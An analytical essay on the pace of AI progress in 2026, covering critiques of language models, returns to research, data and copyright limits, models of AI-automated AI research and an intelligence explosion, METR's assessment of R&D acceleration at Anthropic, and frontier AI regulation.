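Progress did not stall in 2026, but something was still missing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published that November, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index, yet Fable scored 17 points higher on the real work. Sutskever described this kind of gap between tests and work, though Fable's average of 82 percent does not suggest a dead end.

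### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, told an audience at Brown University that language models are essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). He left Meta after 12 years and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion.

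LeCun wants to build world models, which take the present state of the world and a possible action and predict the state that would follow. A system with such a model can plan by imagining several actions, predicting the result of each and choosing the best. LeCun objects that almost no present AI agents can predict what their actions will do. His company's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next and leaves out most of the detail. In a video of a street, for example, the aim is to predict useful things such as where a car is going, and to ignore how every leaf will move because predicting that is hopeless.

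LeCun also argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, a claim he made in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). In earlier talks he estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry 2 million bytes a second, that comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model. The comparison is loose, because one second of vision looks much like the next and most of those bytes add nothing new. His argument still supports a weaker claim, that developers short of text have plenty of video.

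Sutskever agrees with LeCun that people learn better than machines, but he doubts one of LeCun's favourite examples, the teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Evolution may have given people excellent vision and movement before the first lesson. He thinks mathematics and programming are better evidence, because people learn them from few examples even though they are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

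The strengths of 2026 models are hard to use as evidence against LeCun because he already acknowledges them. Predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics, he said in Seoul in October, but most information in the real world is much less predictable (The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026)). He offers robots as a test, since none can do what a ten-year-old can do without training. That is a reasonable test of human-like intelligence but a poor test of whether frontier progress is about to slow, because much of AI research is coding and mathematics, and language models could help with it for years even if they still couldn't clear a table.

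LeCun's own approach has produced fewer results so far. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports that in a study posted on 29 October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero say a small model with good data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If that holds up, it would save a lot of compute. But a better picture still has to improve performance on tasks people care about, and LeCun doesn't expect quick results. He said at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human intelligence.

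### Sutton's bitter lesson

The classic argument on the other side is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers tend to treat their compute as fixed because it changes little during one project, so the obvious way to do better is to build in what people know about the problem. This works for a while, but then chips get cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra compute overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

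Chess is his best-known case. The program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced systems that used hand-designed features.

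Sutton's essay is about which ideas last, though people often cite it as proof that ideas don't matter. Search and learning, the two methods he recommends, are both ideas. Sutskever is looking for a better general way of learning, and LeCun wants a system that learns physics by watching, so neither is making the mistake Sutton describes. Sutton does give a reason to doubt that a clever small model will stay ahead for long. If its method is good, somebody with more chips will use it on a larger model.

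Much of what has happened since the first reasoning models fits Sutton's lesson. Developers let a model attempt a problem many times and strengthen whatever led to right answers, which takes a great deal of compute and little knowledge of how people solve such problems. The practice problems fit less well, because designing exercises skill by skill builds in human knowledge. Sutskever has heard that all the companies have teams that keep producing them. By Sutton's reasoning, this should help for some years and then level off. Sutton also told Patel in September 2025 that he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models trained on human text.

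### Research secrecy

Even if there are enough ideas, they may not reach the people who could use them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind complained in January 2026 that commercial pressure had made companies keep research private that they might once have published. Albergotti describes this as slowing the exchange of ideas, though Hassabis added that slower progress might be a good thing. Sutskever's interview contains a small example of the problem. When asked how a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, he said he had many opinions but circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

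Researchers at other leading developers told Albergotti that secrecy makes no difference, because people change jobs so often that the companies might as well publish. They are probably right about the big ideas. OpenAI did not explain how it had trained its first reasoning model, but four months after the model's release the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a working method for training a comparable one. A delay of a few months is short compared with the years some ideas take to mature.

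Secrecy probably does more harm by causing duplicated work. A developer that tries something expensive and fails has no reason to warn its competitors, so several may pay for the same failure. Secrecy also shuts out universities, which can't hire someone from OpenAI to find out what the company knows. Nobody has measured either effect, and Hassabis didn't estimate the size of the slowdown.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

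Economists have studied whether research as a whole is running into diminishing returns. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a field keeps growing at the same rate while it employs more and more researchers, each of them must be contributing less. The main example in a 2017 working paper by Bloom and colleagues is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity fell by about 6.8 percent a year for chips and about 5 percent a year for crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

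The title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is slightly misleading. Bloom and colleagues count an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so each new idea has to add more in absolute terms than the one before it. They remark that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. Growth can stay fast even as it gets harder to achieve. Moore's law held for nearly half a century because the industry kept hiring more researchers. Research effort grew by about 7 percent a year and transistor density by about 35 percent, so every 1 percent of extra effort went with about 5 percent more density, which is a very good return.

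Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, applied a more general version of the model to software:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, I is the research input and θ is a constant. A larger β means improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. A larger λ means extra research done at the same time helps more. The ratio r = λ/β combines the two effects. When research input and efficiency both grow steadily, 1 percent more input brings r percent more efficiency, so doubling the input eventually multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

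| Field | Estimate of r | 90% interval | Efficiency gain from doubling research input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 | 1.8 times |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.1 | 2.1 times |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.4 | 2.7 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.7 | 3.0 times |
| SAT solvers, programs for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.3–6.9 | 12 times |

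(The interval for Stockfish is worked out from its standard error.)

Research on software seems to yield higher returns than research in general, since the same method gives an r of only about 0.25 for the American economy. But most of these estimates rest on weak data. For every field except chess, Erdil and colleagues had a single figure for the speed of progress over many years, and they measured research input by counting the people who wrote papers. Chess has far better data, including a record of how many tests the developers of the chess program Stockfish ran each day. Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when they added a small neural network to judge positions, which shows how much one idea can still improve a mature program.

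Erdil and colleagues also found a problem in the economy-wide data that Bloom and colleagues used. The number of researchers and American productivity both rose fairly smoothly, which makes it hard to show that one caused the other. A standard test could not rule out that researchers had no effect (p = 0.13). Few people believe they had none, but the result means that the precise estimate for the whole economy deserves little trust.

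Frontier developers have increased research effort much faster than chipmakers ever did, multiplying both their staff and their compute within a few years. Software progress has shown no clear sign of slowing, though the estimates are too rough to reveal a modest decline. So ideas about AI may well be getting harder to find, with the growth in effort making up for the difficulty. If growth in the chip supply slows around the end of the decade, software progress would start to slow too.

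### AI as a source of ideas

If ideas are scarce, AI itself might supply them. In October 2026, AI disproved a widely held assumption about the problem 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether some combination of true and false values satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition can be satisfied in three ways. Computer scientists had assumed that the time needed for the hardest cases must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and had built many other results on that assumption. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, published that month, reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI's AI also refuted the assumption and produced a computer-checked proof.

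Claude's discovery contradicts the claim that language models only rearrange what people already know. Four days earlier, LeCun had said that AI merely replays human knowledge, except in mathematics and software, according to iNews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026).

AI models did less well in Epoch AI's November 2026 test on research tasks. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

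The two results are compatible because the tasks were different. Computer scientists had posed the 3-SAT question decades before, and a proof is either right or wrong, so a model can discard failures and keep trying. Epoch AI's research tasks had no equivalent of a proof checker, so a model had to judge for itself whether its first attempt was good enough and which results mattered.

AI research includes both kinds of work. Making a program train the same model in less time is a well-defined problem with a quick test, and models should be good at finding ideas for it. Epoch AI's test was closer to deciding which of fifty promising methods deserves a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The best evidence would be a list of the new methods in a frontier model and who or what thought of each. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish the share of technical advances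 that AI produced.

### Running out of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would probably use up all high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 revision was less pessimistic, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved about as useful as books and articles, and because models can benefit from training on the same text several times. It estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected the largest training runs to need all of it between 2026 and 2032.

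That window has now opened, and limited text has already reduced the gains from larger pre-training runs, according to Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Overall progress kept its pace because developers had found other things to train on. One is synthetic data, which an existing model writes, often by rephrasing human text or working through problems step by step. The other is practice environments for reinforcement learning, which pair a task, such as repairing software, with an automatic way to grade the result.

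Developers can use practice environments to make up for a shortage of data, but doing so takes more compute and money. A model may take thousands of steps to reach an answer, and in the simplest version it learns nothing until that answer is graded. Sutskever had heard that developers already used more compute on this kind of training than on pre-training. He expects improvements from value functions, which estimate partway through whether an attempt is going well. A chess player makes a similar judgment when losing a piece, without waiting for the end of the game.

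Spending on new data goes to people who know things that nobody has written down. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Mercor, a marketplace for such experts, had revenue running at about $2 billion a year by mid-2026, although much of that covers ordinary work and the company's own margin. These sums are small compared with spending on chips.

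Forethought distinguishes between shortages in the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Coverage looks hardest to fix, because the internet is full of finished code but contains few records of a good researcher deciding which experiment to run. Training on one kind of task doesn't improve a model on all the others, so developers may have to build environments for nearly every part of a researcher's job. The shortage of data is also partly a shortage of ideas, because better learning methods would reduce the need for data. Language models now learn from 100,000 to a million times as many words as a person ever takes in.

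### Would data stop rapid software progress?

Forethought also considers a more extreme case, in which AI takes over AI research and improves its own software very quickly while the number of chips stays about the same. It accepts that the need for data could significantly delay the start of this process. But it argues that once the process starts, the need for data would slow it without stopping it from accelerating.

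Better software reduces the need for data as well as compute, so this kind of progress doesn't require ever more text. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a related point from Ho's 2024 study, that most better methods work by getting more out of each piece of data.

Quality is a bigger problem. Today developers improve their data by drawing on human experts and complex software that people have built. Once models are better than the experts, they will have to create better examples than any that exist. Forethought thinks they can, because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, and because a model can produce work above its usual standard by thinking longer.

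Current models learned about the Transformer from a vast number of tutorials, discussions and programs that people wrote about it. When AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, and a model that needs many examples may be worse at using its own invention than it was at using the Transformer. AI can write the missing material, but this takes time and compute.

Forethought replies that both difficulties slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose the first big improvement would take four months and the next one month. If a lack of human data makes each take 50 percent longer, they take six months and six weeks instead, so progress still speeds up.

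This is the weakest step, because Forethought gives no evidence that the handicap stays the same. As models move further from anything people have written, human data may become less useful, and people will find it harder to tell whether the AI's own examples are any good. In the example, progress would stop accelerating only if the second handicap made a one-month step take six times as long. But if the steps would take four months and three and a half months without handicaps, then handicaps of 50 and 75 percent would be enough, because both steps would take about six months.

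A reader of the essay raised a related objection. Research taste has to keep up with a changing field, so a researcher must learn from the few examples that the newest methods provide. AI that still needs far more examples than a person might therefore never start a rapid acceleration. Forethought replies that AI can compensate by working faster, running in greater numbers and knowing more, and that people would continue to do the parts where data is scarce. That may be true, but then the number of good researchers would still limit the pace.

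### Copyright and the supply of data

Courts also affect how much text developers can use. No American court has stopped a frontier developer from training on copyrighted work, but the law is unsettled. In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that AI companies had made fair use of books, which requires no permission. One judge added that such copying will often be illegal, and the other ruled that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

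On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, holding that it was not fair use to train a competing search tool on case summaries from the legal database Westlaw. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, so the decision doesn't settle the question for language models, as The Rio Times noted in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). The ruling is a clearer warning to companies that want to train on a competitor's database in order to replace it.

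So far, copyright has raised the price of data more than it has reduced the supply. Anthropic's settlement cost about as much as two weeks of its compute in the third quarter of 2026. A start-up could not pay that, so requiring licences for everything would favour the richest developers. It would also push them further towards synthetic data and practice environments, though the models that generate synthetic data were trained on human text.

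The largest risk comes from pending cases. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still undecided in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully copied work, and a training set can contain millions of works. A defeat on that scale would threaten a company's finances long before it caused a shortage of training text.

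## If AI does the research, what becomes the limit?

If AI models take over most AI research, shortages of people and ideas would matter less, and each generation of models could find ways to make the next more capable. The pace would then depend on how much each round of improvement adds to the next and on what else limits the research.

### The loop and its condition

Cunningham and colleagues show that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily set off an "intelligence explosion", because improvements may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. The mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that it unquestionably would. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if the number of people and chips stayed fixed, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

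Let A be the efficiency of the methods, C the capability of the models, and R research effort, which combines the work of people, the work of AI and experiments. The condition is

r × ε(R,C) × ε(C,A) > 1

The return to research, r, which Erdil and colleagues estimated for chess programs and other software, is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. ε(R,C) is the percentage by which research effort rises when models become 1 percent more capable, and ε(C,A) is the percentage by which capability rises when methods become 1 percent more efficient. Multiplying all three gives the percentage gain in efficiency that a 1 percent gain produces after one trip around the loop. If the product is greater than 1, the next round of gains is bigger than the last.

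### How strong the loop was in early 2026

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among past models, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that better methods help as much as an equal increase in compute. They also assume that software progress and research effort both grew threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. The condition then holds if each extra index point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

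They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 percent per point (ln 4 / 16).

At 9 percent, the product of the three terms is about 0.6. A 10 percent gain in efficiency would lead to a further 6 percent, then 3.6 percent, and so on, for a total of about 25 percent, or two and a half times the original gain. The loop would amplify each discovery but would not cause runaway growth.

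The threshold is uncertain because it depends on the rate of software progress, which nobody knows. The table varies only that rate, with research effort tripling each year throughout.

| Software progress per year | Return to research, r | Rise in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.6 | 24% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 5 times | 1.5 | 11% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

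On Anson Ho's best guess of 10 times a year, the 9 percent estimate would already be above the threshold.

However, 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated, and a person's productivity is only one part of research effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If people's work counts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive raises total effort by a factor of only about 1.6, or 3 percent per point, which is below every threshold in the table.

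It also averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the newest models may add more per point than older ones did. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months.

AI may also help only with the easier parts of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute to zero, training would still need half as much compute as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve hold it back. Those parts are most likely to be choices that are expensive to check, such as the basic design of a model.

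### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

Whether AI researchers can speed up progress without more chips depends on how easily labour replaces experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu based their two conflicting estimates of this on what developers bought. When pay rises relative to the price of compute, a cost-cutting company should buy more compute for each employee, and the size of that shift reveals how easily one replaces the other:

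ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

Here K is research compute, L the number of staff, w their pay, p the price of compute and σ the elasticity of substitution. If pay doubled relative to the price of compute and companies responded by using four times as much compute per employee, σ would be 2.

Between 2014 and 2024, compute became far cheaper relative to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. That is why the estimate based on raw compute is as high as 2.58.

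The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead. The price of one such experiment is the price of compute multiplied by the size of a frontier training run. Those runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment rose faster than pay. In this version of the data, companies did not respond as expected by economising on experiments and relying more on staff, and the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

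Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, because The Information had reported that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, and final training runs 10 percent. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also holds constant the number of frontier experiments a company could run, which the second version is supposed to track. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

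The version with raw compute also has a problem. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have left σ about the same, but σ fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is some reason to prefer the version with experiments, though its near-zero estimate deserves little trust.

If σ is below 1, a fixed number of chips puts a ceiling on research effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if new methods made further methods so much easier to find that even a constant human staff would have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

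AI might raise the limit by learning more from small tests. If a researcher can predict the result of a full-sized run from a run one-thousandth the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume this skill stays at the level of human researchers. AI that was much better at it would need fewer chips, but it would have to judge well which small results will hold up at scale, and AI models have been weak at this kind of judgment.

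### More tasks, or cheaper work

Tadepalli objects to models that treat many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Taken literally, these models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

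AI has to quickly learn new research tasks and use less computing power for each task. If it becomes more efficient but can't learn new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks become the limit. If it learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work, so each task gets less computing power.

To estimate how fast capability grows, Tadepalli uses the time horizon published by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's test, he calculates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that people still have to do.

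For efficiency, his central estimate is growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and he puts the growth of research staff at about 2.4-fold. He divides each kind of progress by the growth in research input, and a result above 1 means that it is fast enough to sustain an explosion:

| Kind of progress | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
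| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The 49 percent is the share of simulations that end in an explosion when Tadepalli draws the inputs from the range of published estimates. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 percent of simulations. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress ends in an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

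The model leaves out training compute and experimental compute. Its 49 percent figure therefore doesn't account for the shortage of experiments that Whitfill and Wu were trying to measure, and adding such a shortage could only make an explosion less likely.

### If compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, November 2025) takes nearly the opposite view. In their model, more compute improves AI models directly and also allows more of the experiments that produce better methods. Since compute and the time horizon had both grown at steady rates since 2019, they conclude that the horizon grows in proportion to compute, so halving compute's growth rate would halve the horizon's. Under OpenAI's projections of its compute, AI would manage month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability about seven years later than a simple extension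 of the trend suggests.

The forecast depends on how heavily software progress relies on growing compute. Tadepalli uses the same work's estimate that better methods account for 46 percent of the growth in the time horizon. Growth in training compute may fall from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year around the end of the decade. If methods kept improving at their old rate, the horizon would then double about every 171 days instead of every 131. If methods slowed along with compute, it would double every 230 days. A hundredfold increase in task length would take 2.4 years on the present trend, 3.1 years in the first case and 4.2 in the second.

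Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that a purely software-driven explosion in AI progress can't happen, so their forecast isn't evidence against one. It describes what would happen if AI systems doing research needed chips as much as human researchers do.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether the loop has started to speed up AI progress comes from METR's study of one company, Anthropic. METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

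METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that unreleased models matter a good deal, since Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 without the newest of them.

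When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4 times. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so comparing the company only with its own past would exaggerate the change. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's own record the better guide.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of it. If the total speed-up was a factor of 1.9, the central figure, Anthropic would have sped up by a factor of about 1.2 without AI. People still direct the work, and staff told METR that AI mostly assists them rather than contributing on its own.

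METR also looked at methods, training compute, experimental compute and data, and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as new information came in.

That is compatible with Anthropic's statement to investors that it is short of compute, because more chips would help Anthropic even though a lack of them has not stopped its models from improving. The assessment also does not show that AI research can do without growing compute. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew about fivefold in the year to September 2026, so METR was observing AI researchers whose supply of chips was still expanding quickly.

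### How much weight the assessment can bear

The most serious weakness is that outsiders can't check it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. To avoid helping other developers go faster, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but accepted that they make the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions match his own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

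There is still some reason to trust METR's judgment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's own documents also support that judgment. The company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low. These estimates are not independent of METR's, since both draw on the same company's data.

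The benchmarks cover only well-specified tasks with answers that are easy to check, and AI improves fastest on such tasks. Progress on the vaguer parts of research could be much slower. Progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make even ordinary gains afterwards look fast.

A faster trend doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI points out that the earlier speed-up that began with reasoning models coincided with a new way of training and using models. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Its figure of 80 percent is therefore a judgment with little public evidence behind it.

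The staff's estimates of their own productivity add little evidence. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considers such polls very weak evidence. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed they were working faster with AI tools when the tools were slowing them down.

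Counting code is not much better. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer programs for the same job, or programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. A note from METR (2026) suggests that the second kind of code could be worth only 5 to 20 percent as much as normal code.

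The same July note includes a guess that overall research would move twice as fast once each researcher was about 3.5 times as productive, because research needs compute as well as labour. If every further doubling of productivity helped as much, a true 12-fold gain would make research about four times as fast, but METR found only a doubling. Either the staff greatly overestimated their gains, which is likely, or a shortage of something else is already holding research back. In the labour and compute example at the start, with a σ of 0.5, 12 times the labour raises output only 1.8 times, so a real 12-fold gain could still have only doubled the pace if experiments were scarce.

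### Does METR's finding overturn the September estimate?

Faster progress at Anthropic does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. Cunningham, of METR, and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in staff or chips, and Anthropic had much more of both in 2026 than in 2025. A loop with a strength of 0.6 could still double the pace for a time as better models arrived and the company used them more.

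The 12-fold figure from the polls doesn't settle it either. Spread over 16 index points, it would be an increase of 15.5 percent a point, just above the threshold. But the staff were using a newer and better model than Opus 4.8. If that model scored 25 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the increase would be about 10 percent a point, and even less after allowing for exaggeration and for the compute that research needs.

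The assessment does cast doubt on another number in the calibration, the threefold yearly rate of software progress. At that rate, and with training compute growing fivefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. To double the pace of capability gains, it would have to grow 15 × 15, or 225-fold, a year. If training compute still grew only fivefold, better methods would have to supply the other 45-fold. That is close to the top of the range Ho thought likely for the industry, and it is hard to believe. With the 1.4-fold speed-up that METR found when it included all developers, the same calculation gives about ninefold, which is much more plausible. Models may also have gained points by using more compute to answer each question, or by improving more on benchmark tasks than on others.

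Either rate would lower the September threshold, unless research effort had sped up just as much. Research effort has very likely grown faster than threefold a year, given how much AI labour Anthropic now uses, and this raises the threshold again. METR saw the company's internal records of algorithmic efficiency and of its spending on AI agents, which are close to the numbers that both Cunningham and colleagues and Tadepalli say they most need. Anthropic redacted these details, among others.

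A developer could test directly whether chips would replace people as the limit. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI agents as a cheaper substitute for extra staff. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

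## What do AI rules protect the public from, and what do they leave uncovered?

METR could study Anthropic only because the company gave it access, and Anthropic then decided how much of the evidence outsiders could read. Laws do require some things of developers, such as publishing their plans for severe risks or reporting certain accidents. These laws come from the European Union, three American states and China; the US Congress has not passed one on frontier models. Elon Musk and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord on AI regulation with President Trump in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

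### What the laws require

| Rules | Who is covered | Time limit for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 training operations | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
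| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China, several sets of measures | Generative AI services for the public on the mainland | Depends on general network-security rules | Fines under other laws, and suspension of the service |

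The EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Since August 2025 these companies have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model was trained with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and the company must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

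The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, including social scoring and, with few exceptions, software that infers people's emotions at work or school. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, added more bans in July 2026 and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The new bans cover AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent or images of child abuse. They took effect on 2 December, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

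The Omnibus also postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses, which were due to start in August 2026. The rules for stand-alone systems now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products start on 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. The stand-alone systems include software for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and the products include medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review.

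The three American state laws concern catastrophes. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* defines these as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The danger must come from help with weapons of mass destruction, crimes the AI commits by itself, or a loss of control. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks, and a report on each new frontier model at release. Each state's attorney general enforces its law, and injured people cannot sue under the New York or Illinois law.

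New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. The act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Illinois followed in July and went further by requiring a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028.

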